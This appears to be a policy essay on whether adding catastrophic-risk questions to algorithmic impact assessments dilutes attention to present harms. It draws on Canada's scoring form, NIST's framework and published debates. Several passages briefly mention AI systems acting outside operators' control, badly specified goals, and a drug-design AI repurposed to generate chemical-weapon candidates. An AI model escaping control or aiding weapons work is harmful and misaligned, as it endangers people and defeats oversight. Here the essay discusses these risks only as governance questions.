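# Whether catastrophic-risk questions in AI impact assessments draw attention away from present harms

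## What impact assessments ask, and what the dispute is about

An impact assessment is a structured, documented examination of a project's or system's likely effects that an organisation makes before deciding whether to proceed. The United States has required them for many large building projects since 1970, and people who work on human rights, privacy and city finance have their own versions. An algorithmic impact assessment examines an automated or AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. Someone answers a set of questions about what the system does, whom it could hurt and what the organisation will do about that. In the better arrangements, someone else reads the answers and can object to them.

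Most questions in AI impact assessments concern present harms, which people have already documented from AI in use, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of services and loss of privacy. Some safety researchers, including Barrett and colleagues, have proposed adding catastrophic-risk questions, which ask whether a system could cause or contribute to mass casualties or to comparably severe and wide harm. Many scholars of AI ethics fear dilution, meaning that the additions would take away some of the effort, weight, scrutiny or money that present harms now receive. Many safety advocates have a different but compatible complaint, structural blindness, which means that a form cannot register a kind of harm if none of its questions, scales or triggers refers to it. They think forms built around present harms cannot register tail risk, the risk of an outcome with low probability and extreme severity,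 for this reason.

### Where the practice comes from

In Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Emanuel Moss and four colleagues compare impact assessments in five older fields to work out what an algorithmic version would need. They define impact assessment as a single process that documents an undertaking, evaluates its possible impacts and assigns responsibility for them. Assigning responsibility matters most to them. Following the sociologist Mark Bovens, they describe accountability as a relationship between an "actor", which must explain and justify its conduct, and a "forum", which can question the actor and pass a judgement that may carry consequences.

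Environmental assessment is the clearest example. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming, so the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) required an assessment as part of its permit application. Anadarko hired a consultancy, which sent fieldworkers to record the condition of the soil, air and water, the vulnerable species and the archaeological remains. The consultants then estimated how the wells would affect each of these, compared with a smaller drilling plan and with no drilling at all. The federal Bureau of Land Management made the statement public, took comments from anyone, and decided on the permit. Such a forum can ask for changes, delay a project or refuse it, and opponents can argue in court that the assessment was inadequate, as they did over the Dakota Access oil pipeline. This process doesn't guarantee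 good coverage of ordinary harms. Data & Society cites analyses which found that some environmental assessments had failed to examine the effects on the communities living closest to dangerous facilities.

Human-rights assessments are less tightly regulated. In 2018, under pressure over its part in the violence that drove more than half a million Rohingya out of Myanmar, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights there. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, reported on rights such as security, privacy and non-discrimination, and made recommendations. No law required the assessment, no outside body could reject it, and Facebook decided for itself how to respond.

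Data protection falls between the two. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to assess risky handling of personal data, but companies mostly do the assessments themselves and can choose whether to publish the results. Data & Society found in 2021 that proposals for algorithmic impact assessments often shared a weakness with human-rights assessments, because the organisation being assessed was accountable to itself.

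In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski places impact assessment within a wider turn towards risk regulation, a choice she thinks has consequences that lawmakers tend to overlook. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt the technology and then tries to fix its problems, and it works best on problems that are easy to quantify. It also comes in several versions. Kaminski treats NEPA as a model of democratic oversight, and it differs a good deal from the lighter management standards that companies apply to themselves. "Impact assessment" can therefore mean a document that a federal agency, the public and a judge may all scrutinize, or a questionnaire in a company's files. Adding a new question will probably have different effects in each.

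### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Impact assessments measure harm indirectly, through impacts. Data & Society calls impacts "evaluative constructs", meaning that people have to define them and make them measurable. For a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, which is a proxy for the harm of a woman unfairly failing to get the job. Such proxies can be good or bad measures of the harm.

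The report's examples show how much an assessment can leave out. When Menlo Park, California, considered a new development in 2016, its consultants estimated the effects on schools, policing and jobs by converting each into a cost or revenue for the city budget. This made the effects comparable, but it also meant that a worse school counted only to the extent that it cost the city money. In the Myanmar report, the consultants wrote of "rights holders" throughout and never used the word "refugee", although many of these people were by then living in the world's largest refugee camp.

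Whoever chooses the questions therefore largely decides what counts. *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments* extends this point to who conducts the assessment, when it takes place, who participates, and whether the public can see the result. Kaminski adds that hard-to-quantify harms tend to be overlooked, along with the marginalised people who suffer them.

Ethics scholars developed this line of thought to criticise thin technical metrics, but safety advocates can use it equally well. Data & Society lists "unassessed harms" among the ways an assessment can fail, because a process that considers too narrow a range of harms will not address the ones it leaves out. This point is not limited to discrimination. But the same report also recommends keeping impacts as close as possible to actual harms, and a catastrophe that has never happened is very far from any harm people have experienced.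 Both sides can find support in the report, which may be one reason the dispute has lasted.

### The argument that catastrophe crowds out present harms

The argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, called in a letter for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The researchers who wrote that paper replied three days later through the research institute DAIR. They called the risks in the letter hypothetical and tied them to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of systems in use (DAIR, 2023). Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, or even dominate them.

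These critics were mostly writing about public debate and research agendas. Applied to a form, and put together from several of them, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Assessors have limited time and expertise, so a new topic takes some of both from the topics already on the form.
2. Nobody can check an answer about a speculative catastrophe, so the effort spent on it yields nothing that a reviewer could hold the organisation to.
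3. Firms would rather discuss distant risks than harms for which they may be liable today, and they will direct their effort accordingly.
4. People whom AI systems harm now therefore lose standing, both as voices in the discussion and as possible claimants.

The claim about time has some support in the older fields. A single environmental assessment can employ wildlife biologists, archaeologists, chemists and ethnographers, and Data & Society notes that using a wider range of methods catches more impacts but costs more. An agency that lacks staff and money may not carry out assessments at all. This evidence does not show that organisations do less on discrimination when they broaden their assessments, since they could spend more instead.

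The worry that answers can't be checked applies more strongly to some catastrophic-risk questions than to others. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe the research behind claims of extinction as "scant and broadly disputed". An assessor can offer little except opinion on whether some future descendant of a system might escape human control, but can have somebody test whether a particular model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The premise does not distinguish between these two kinds of question.

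The most pointed claim is about what firms prefer. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which counted the Musk Foundation as a major donor. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR similarly complained that talk of powerful digital minds moves responsibility away from the companies that build them. This account of motives is plausible but hard to test, and it is less obviously true of forms than of speeches. A chief executive risks very little by speculating on stage about the end of the world, but an executive who signs a document stating that the firm's product could contribute to mass casualties has created evidence.

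The part about standing is where the critics' deeper objection lies, I think it is fair to say of their writings as a whole.

 

DAIR insisted that people such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants facing automated border controls "should have a say in this conversation". Domínguez Hernández and colleagues likewise point out that the communities AI harms most have little part in decisions about it. An abstract catalogued beside *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments* in the US National Science Foundation's repository describes how people harmed by algorithms struggle to get a hearing in court, and suggests that impact assessments could give them documents to contest. If so, a less detailed section on discrimination would give claimants less to contest.

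Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call the result a "visibility gap between real-world consequences and speculative risks". They partly blame two international initiatives of 2023, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. They reviewed 167 papers and identified 14 categories of risk and harm to individuals, societies and the biosphere. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms by 2023, but it does not measure attention. The claim that concern about catastrophe drew policymakers' attention away from those harms rests on the paper's interpretation of the two initiatives and on earlier critics.

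### AlgorithmWatch's position in between

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that investigates automated systems, accepts more of the safety case than DAIR does. Writing for the organisation in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and reject only an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They also accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other.

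They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless series of future generations, because the product exceeds anything that affects only people alive now, and respect for those people's rights then counts for almost nothing. They add that the 1% usually comes from experts' personal judgement, not from an observed frequency. Longtermists may also overlook slower routes to disaster, such as rights violations that erode democracy until a society can no longer coordinate against any large threat.

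They share the suspicion about motives, arguing that companies can safely worry about superintelligence because either the technology stays controllable and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. For the present, they favour, among other things, better tools for the fundamental rights impact assessments that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires from certain organisations deploying high-risk AI systems.

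The objection applies only to a scoring rule that multiplies each risk's probability by its severity and prioritizes the risk with the largest product. A form can include a catastrophic-risk question without using that rule.

### The argument for asking about catastrophe

Safety advocates begin with severity. Their simplest argument is that expected harm equals probability times magnitude, *p* × *m*. To use invented numbers, a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to ten million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, more than a certain loss of twenty lives. An assessor who ignores every outcome below some threshold of likelihood will miss the larger figure. This version of the argument counts only people alive now, not future generations, so the most striking part of AlgorithmWatch's objection does not apply to it. It still depends on a guess at *p*. It also still faces the moral objection,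 since someone who holds that benefits elsewhere cannot offset a violation of basic rights will not accept that the two figures belong on one scale.

The next step concerns unassessed harms. An assessor whose questions cover only privacy and bias may check for both very carefully and still have no place to record that the system could help someone make a pathogen.

Most systems of accountability assume that somebody can learn from a failure and compensate the victims. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that if superintelligent AI threatens human existence, humanity probably gets "only one chance" to respond correctly. Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors who can learn, but nobody can compensate the dead. An assessment before the decision would then have to do work that courts and regulators normally do afterwards.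 But many present harms, such as a wrongful arrest, are also irreversible for the person who suffers them, so the argument has to rest on scale as well as irreversibility.

Some catastrophic risks are more speculative than others. Swoboda and colleagues complain that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they distinguish two routes to extinction: AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, and people misusing AI or having accidents with it, for instance in making biological or chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The Myanmar case fits poorly into the division between present and catastrophic harms. Facebook's product was ordinary and already in use, but the violence was on a vast scale,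 and a question about contributing to mass casualties would have applied to the product.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, accept safety advocates' concern about catastrophe but dispute how they organise the work. They argue that a safety field confined to catastrophic harm from future systems shuts out experts on bias, misinformation and privacy whose knowledge would help with catastrophe too. Their best example is that a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text on which its developers trained it. Some feared catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democratic control, are also larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that researchers find it much easier to assess work on existing systems, and that a narrow definition of safety lets developers talk about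 safety while resisting effective regulation.

They anticipate the worry that catastrophe would lose priority in a broader field. They reply that it would lose only *automatic* priority, because people should still fund work on catastrophe first if it prevents more harm. They suspect that it does not, but offer no estimate. For impact assessments, the argument supports putting both kinds of question to the same people rather than using a form about catastrophe alone.

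### What Swoboda and colleagues reject in the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues, writing from the safety side, give the most careful answer to the ethics scholars. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that DAIR attacked. Swoboda and colleagues found the argument that existential risk is a distraction mainly in opinion pieces and interviews, and rebuilt it with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

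Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the causal claims. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion by the count they cite. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, and their lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from current harms. But executives had power before anyone worried about extinction, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the claim about corporate framing, and mention that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

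They also argue that these effects don't necessarily cause distraction, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They cite an analysis by Grunewald (2023), who found that search interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. But they concede that the effects could lead to some distraction and that there may be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might give priority to cleaning a training dataset, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

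This defeats the argument in its sweeping form. But the evidence is thinner than the verdict "largely unsupported" suggests, since much of it consists of single episodes. A vetoed bill shows that the catastrophe lobby was defeated, but not how much of the legislature's time the bill took. A more serious problem for the present question is that all the evidence concerns public debate. Newspapers can print more articles and foundations can raise more money, but an official with a form to finish by a deadline has a fixed number of hours. Attention could therefore be close to zero-sum in an office even if it isn't across a country. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces people's concern about present harms, also deal with the wider public.

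### Four places where dilution could occur

"Dilution" covers at least four different losses, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

One kind of attention is the assessor's effort. If a catastrophic-risk question takes a day to answer and the deadline doesn't move, the assessor has one day less for everything else. The loss may be tiny for most systems, because assessors can scope a topic out, which means deciding at the start, with reasons, that the project doesn't need to assess it. A city that wants software to sort parking appeals should be able to scope out mass casualties in a sentence. A shift in effort would show up as shorter or vaguer answers on discrimination after the new questions are added.

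A form's scoring can also reduce the weight of present harms, even if the assessor works as hard as before. Suppose a form awards up to 100 points for present harms and requires stricter controls for any system that scores at least 50% of the available points. A benefits system that scores 60 needs the controls. If the designers add catastrophic-risk questions worth another 50 points, and the benefits system scores zero on them, its total becomes 60 out of 150, or 40%. It no longer needs the controls, though it is no safer. If the threshold were fixed at 50 points instead, the system would still need them. Anyone who can see the scoring rules can check for this kind of dilution.

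Scrutiny comes from the reviewer, who may be an official, a judge or a member of the public with a complaint. A reviewer who sees a dramatic page about pandemics could ask about that instead of error rates. This matters only if somebody reads the form and has some power over the result. Where the organisation reviews itself, or the outside body is what Data & Society calls a "toothless forum", there is little scrutiny to lose.

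The last level is the institution that uses the form, including its staff, money and rules. An agency could keep every question on discrimination and still give its next five posts to specialists in biological weapons. Loi and colleagues have this level in mind when they cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, as do Harding and Kirk-Giannini when they urge AI companies not to keep separate teams for "ethics" and "safety". This is probably where the largest losses could occur, but also where it would be hardest to show that a question on a form caused them, since budgets change for many reasons.

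The available cases provide more evidence on some of these than on others. Canada's government form converts answers into a score, so it provides evidence about scoring but much less about how carefully anyone reads the result. The American and European environmental laws are better evidence on effort and scrutiny because they have been in use for decades, with agencies and courts acting as the forum. The EU's code for general-purpose AI concerns institutional rules. Developers' release reports show what a company chose to test and publish, which allows some inference about effort but little about budgets. The survey experiments measure what members of the public worry about, which could affect assessors only indirectly, through the institutions that the public influences.

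## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: a form built around present harms

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make decisions about people or help an official make them. The answers produce a score, which sets a level from I to IV, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Because the government publishes the questions and scoring rules, anyone can check what the form leaves out and work out the effect of adding questions about catastrophic risk.

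### How the questionnaire works

The form is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds about 97 federal institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to Canada, hiring a public servant and authorising a new drug. The directive also covers systems that don't use AI, such as hand-written rules, if they replace or assist an official's judgement.

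The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the effects of the decision, 22 for the project's circumstances, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final result online.

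The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points and concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They affect the result only above a threshold. If *R* is the number of risk points and *M* the number of mitigation points, then

- current score = *R*, if *M* is below 80% of 77
- current score = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% of 77 or more.

A department therefore needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction, and gets no deduction with fewer. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, then falls into one of four bands. The table shows the main duties for each band in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Secretariat has since reviewed again.

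| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

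The boundary between levels II and III matters most to the people a system affects, because a person must make the final decision at level III and above.

### Which questions could register a catastrophe

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Many concern present harms, and no risk question mentions mass casualties. A department must state whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination, whether it has checked for variables that act as proxies for protected characteristics, and whether the system would create barriers for people with disabilities.

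An assessor can still use the form to record some catastrophic risks. Suppose a department uses AI to help decide whether to authorise a new drug, and approving a dangerous one could kill a great many people. The assessor could rate the possible effect on health as "very high", the top of a four-step scale, mark the effect as irreversible and perpetual, and explain her reasons in a text box. Other questions use the same scale for rights and freedoms, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems.

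But the top step has no upper limit, so the assessor would probably give the same answers about software that wrongly refuses one patient life-saving treatment. None of the risk questions is about how many people a bad decision could harm. The closest is about the proportion of clients the system will handle, so a system that handles all forty applicants for a permit gets the top answer, and one that handles a fifth of five million pensioners gets the bottom one.

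Likelihood is missing as well. The assessor rates the impact a decision "could have", so she might reasonably either count a one-in-a-million disaster or ignore it. The argument from expected harm needs both a probability and a magnitude, and the answers provide neither in a usable form.

A few other questions touch on how a disaster might start. One is whether malicious actors are especially likely to exploit the system, but its example is fraud and it is worded as if the system were the target, so a tool that could help someone make a nerve agent would not obviously call for a "yes". Others are whether the algorithm keeps learning while in use, whether it connects to other IT systems, and whether the department has a manual alternative if the system is down for a long time. A "yes" to any of these is as consistent with a minor nuisance as with a catastrophe, and the question about alternatives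 does not cover a system that keeps running and does damage.

For two kinds of tail risk, the charge of structural blindness seems to me simply correct.

None of the risk questions covers misuse of the underlying model for other purposes or a system that acts outside its operators' control. The closest question is a request to describe how the department will limit the system to the client needs it has identified. It mainly concerns mission creep, though a thoughtful assessor could use it to discuss control.

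The form also leaves out some slower harms to society. Departments must describe the expected benefits for "clients and Canadian society", but the questions about harm are about clients, other individuals, staff and ecosystems. This is odd, because the directive's stated objective includes reducing risks to Canadian society. The form therefore misses the route to disaster that worries AlgorithmWatch, in which many rights violations gradually erode a democracy.

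One instruction makes these problems worse by requiring assessors who don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. A few questions have an "unsure" or "unknown" option, but otherwise the form treats an unknown risk as a low one. This would be a very bad default for catastrophic-risk questions, since a department that buys a system often won't know what the model inside it can do. It is also a bad default for present harms, because a department that has never looked into how its system affects disabled people faces an easier assessment than one that looked and found a problem.

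### Systems that the form never reaches

Even with better questions, the form would miss most of the AI that worries safety advocates, because the directive doesn't apply to it. The directive covers federal departments, so a private company can release a powerful model worldwide without completing the form. There are also large exclusions within government. According to the Government of Canada, the directive excludes systems that departments use only for research and experimentation, so a federal laboratory could use AI to design molecules without an assessment. It also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, though not the Department of National Defence. It probably doesn't cover software that controls machinery either, unless the software also helps decide something about a person's rights or interests.

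The directive does not cover national security systems, but the government asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to comply as far as they can without compromising security. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that these systems would need additional provisions and that automated decision systems "aren't the only types of AI" (openparliament.ca). Canada has no general AI statute to cover the other types, and Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the June 2026 strategy did not announce one.

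Some of these gaps concern ordinary harms rather than catastrophe. For example, the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding legislation, and a tax agency can harm people in many ways. An ethics scholar and a safety advocate could both reasonably ask for a wider scope before arguing about individual questions.

Safety advocates have tried to change this directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024) invited comments until January 2025. AI Governance & Safety Canada, an advocacy group, responded with *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group wanted safeguards comparable to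 those in nuclear power and aviation. The risk questions that the Secretariat issued that spring require neither scenario planning nor a safety case.

The Secretariat's choice has some merit. Much of what the directive covers is software that sorts applications, summarises files or flags suspicious transactions, and a nuclear-style safety case would be absurd for most of it. But a department can build such software on a general-purpose model with far wider abilities than the task needs, and the form has no question that would distinguish the danger of that system from the danger of a simple sorting program.

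### How departments complete it

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have used the form to assess systems. Departments publish their results, so outsiders can see how they answered.

One published example concerns a machine-learning model that helps staff decide which employment insurance files to recalculate first. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model, the department had to describe how it would confine the system to the client needs it had identified. Its answer begins by stating that strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines is "crucial", which restates the department's obligation without saying how anyone will meet it. This single answer on an older version of the form doesn't show how departments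 behave in general, but it does show that a department can publish an assessment in which the answer to a question about control opens with a generic statement. The assessment tool calculates the impact level automatically, so its score presumably depends on the boxes that assessors tick and not on the quality of their written answers.

An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes, or about 26 seconds a question. Most of the work must lie in gathering information beforehand. If extra questions dilute an assessor's effort, they would do so at that stage. A yes-or-no question about pathogens takes half a minute if she already knows the answer, and perhaps weeks if she has to commission tests.

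The online version also stored answers only on the user's own computer, and the government encouraged people to use it as often as they liked. This helps with planning, but a team could also change its answers until it reached a convenient level, and nobody outside would know about the earlier attempts. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts get involved only from level II upwards, so a department whose own answers put it at level I gets no outside review.

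The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems aware of these weaknesses. One goal in its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* is to "increase and verify" departments' compliance, which suggests that it thought compliance was incomplete. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that reviewers examine the completed assessment as well as the system, and that departments test for infringements of human rights and keep a record of clients' complaints.

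The questionnaire has also grown, from 85 questions (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to 106 today. If every new question takes effort away from the old ones, assessors should already be putting somewhat less effort into the questions on present harms. Comparing published assessments from before and after the expansion would test this, and would provide decent evidence of how further questions, on catastrophe or anything else, would affect assessors' effort.

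### What a single total already hides

Even without catastrophic-risk questions, a single total can hide a serious threat to one right among many reassuring answers about other things. The 20 questions about the effects of a decision are together worth 52 points. A system with the worst answers to all 20 and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That is level II, where the system may still decide alone. A real system that threatened rights so badly would also score points for its data and algorithm, but the example shows how little one answer affects the total. If the question about rights and freedoms carries average weight, the worst answer to it adds about 1.5 percentage points.

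The mitigation deduction adds to the problem. A system with 98 risk points, or 58%, is at level III. If the department earns 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the system drops to level II. The requirement for a human to make the final decision would then no longer apply, even if the danger was to people's health and the department had earned those points mostly for good privacy practice and thorough consultation.

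Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, observes that risk-based regulation can give fundamental rights varying degrees of importance, and can either allow or rule out compromising them. The designers of the Canadian form made that choice when they assigned points to its questions. They made questions about data worth slightly more in total than questions about effects on people, and a person refused a benefit bears the consequences of that weighting.

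One reason to keep a total anyway is that several moderate problems can add up to a bad system even if none would justify strict controls alone. Another is that a number gives departments less room to argue about their duties. The published results also show the separate answers, so a critic can point out that a level II system got "very high" for its effect on rights, but the critic can't use that answer to trigger the stricter safeguards.

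### What happens if designers add catastrophe to the total

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a form is worth 100 points, with level boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A system that assesses benefit claims scores 60, which puts it at level III. A small tool that helps officials with laboratory permits scores 15, or level I, because it handles little personal data and affects few applicants. However, the model inside the permit tool can also give usable instructions for making a pathogen.

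The designers now add catastrophic-risk questions worth 25 points. The answers for the benefits system are all "no", so it scores 60 out of 125, or 48%. That puts it at level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The permit tool gets all 25 new points, for a total of 40 out of 125, or 32%, which is also level II. The combined score is a weaker measure of risks to rights, and the permit tool's low score on the other questions hides its catastrophic risk, so both ethics scholars and safety advocates would have good reason to object.

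Canada's form has the same sensitivity. A system with 93 of the 169 risk points scores 55%, which is level III. If the form added questions worth 17 points and none of them applied to that system, its score would fall to exactly 50%, which is level II.

Giving the new questions more weight doesn't help. For the permit tool to score above 75%, the new questions would have to be worth more than 240 points, about two and a half times as much as the rest of the form. At that weight, the benefits system would score 60 out of 340, or 18%, and fall to level I. Setting the level boundaries in points instead of percentages would keep the benefits system at level III, but the permit tool, with 40 points, would still be at level II. Both changes fail because they still add up two things that have little to do with each other.

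A separate score avoids this. The form would produce one level for present harms and another for catastrophe, and the system would have to meet the duties of the higher one:

final level = the higher of (level for present harms, level for catastrophic risk).

An override rule is simpler. A "yes" to a designated question puts the system at a fixed level, here level IV, whatever the other answers are.

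| Scoring design | Benefits system | Permit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 60%, level III | 15%, level I |
| One total with new questions | 48%, level II | 32%, level II |
| Two separate scores | 60% and 0%, level III | 15% and 100%, level IV |
| Original total plus override | 60%, level III | 15%, raised to level IV |

Both designs must keep the new questions out of the original total, so that a new catastrophic-risk question can raise a system's level but never lower it. If the designers added an override but also counted the 25 points in the denominator, the benefits system would still fall to level II.

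A separate score can distinguish between degrees of danger, but it needs its own points and boundaries, and nobody has much data to base them on. An override depends on the answer to one question. If that question is vague, cautious officials could send parking-appeals software to a committee of ministers, while less cautious ones could answer "no" for any system. An override would work best if the question were about something a person can test, such as whether the model gives usable help with making a biological weapon. The rule about unknown answers would also have to change, or a department could avoid the override by never finding out the answer.

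The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* take a similar approach to deciding whether a system needs an assessment at all. An annex lists systems that always require an impact assessment, so no total score is needed for them. The same idea is useful in tiered assessment, where a short screen determines which systems need a deeper examination.

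Overrides could work for present harms too. The Secretariat could require at least level III whenever the rating for rights and freedoms is "very high", which would fix the weakness in the current total without mentioning catastrophe. Because departments rate themselves, though, such a rule might lead assessors to choose "high" more often.

The level would still have to trigger suitable duties. Canada's level IV requires more expert reviewers, a human decision-maker and approval by ministers. These duties suit a system that might wrongly deport someone, but they would do much less to reduce the risk from the permit tool. Even if a human made every decision about laboratory permits, the model could still explain how to make a pathogen. A catastrophic-risk score would need its own duties, such as having people who know the relevant biology test the tool, restricting who can use it, or replacing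 the model with a less capable one.

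## Safety researchers' proposals to add catastrophic-risk questions

Safety researchers have already written the kind of questions that Canada's form lacks. The most detailed set began as advice to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2022 was drafting an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) recommended wording that NIST, or anyone who follows its framework, could use to look for catastrophic risks.

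All four worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and three of them had also answered an earlier NIST request for comments. According to CITRIS's *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*, that response covered risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and global catastrophes. The researchers were therefore asking early on for attention to both human rights and catastrophe.

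NIST's framework is a guide to running an assessment, and each organisation writes its own forms. The framework has no points or total, so new questions can't lower a system's score as they could on Canada's form. Catastrophic-risk questions could therefore displace other concerns only by taking up people's time and attention.

### What assessors would look for

NIST divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map is the closest to an impact assessment, because it is where an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, before measuring or addressing those risks.

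Barrett and colleagues want assessors to consider unintended uses and misuse as well as the intended use. For example, a company might sell electricity suppliers a customer-service assistant built on a general-purpose language model. The intended use is answering questions about bills, but somebody could foreseeably get the assistant to write phishing messages or answer questions unrelated to electricity. The assessor should list those uses too.

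The assessor then makes a single list of possible harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society as a whole. The assistant might wrongly tell a man that his supplier can disconnect him, or give worse answers to people who write in a minority language. If most suppliers in a country bought it, it might give millions of customers the same false instructions during a blackout. Barrett and colleagues also include guidance on identifying and reducing harms to human rights, so a company that followed all their advice would consider discrimination both as a harm to groups and as a rights violation.

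For catastrophic risk, the proposals mostly add a set of risk factors, which are properties of a system and its surroundings. One is that the same fault could appear at the same time in many high-stakes places, such as parts of the power network. Another is that the system could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one. A third is that developers have specified its goals badly, for instance by substituting a short-term measure for what they want in the long run. An assessor can look for these factors without first imagining a disaster. The accompanying scale for the size of an impact extends to catastrophic effects, so the assessor can distinguish one wrongly disconnected household from a national emergency.

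They also suggest triage, so that organisations put the most effort into systems that show warning signs. This should save assessors time, but perhaps not much. General-purpose models have many possible uses by definition, and a great deal of ordinary software now contains one. If having many possible uses were enough to require a closer look, the billing assistant and nearly every chatbot would need one. Testing what the model can do would be a better filter.

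### What NIST adopted

NIST published the first full version of its framework in January 2023. The framework lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems. It divides harms to people into those affecting individuals, groups and society, and gives discrimination as an example of harm to a group. "Ecosystems" covers the natural environment and interconnected systems such as global finance and supply chains.

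The Map function also requires the organisation to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST explicitly tells the organisation to stop development and deployment safely until it can manage them. However, the framework's core has no list of catastrophic-risk factors like the one Barrett and colleagues proposed, and an organisation that never looks for such risks will have no reason to stop.

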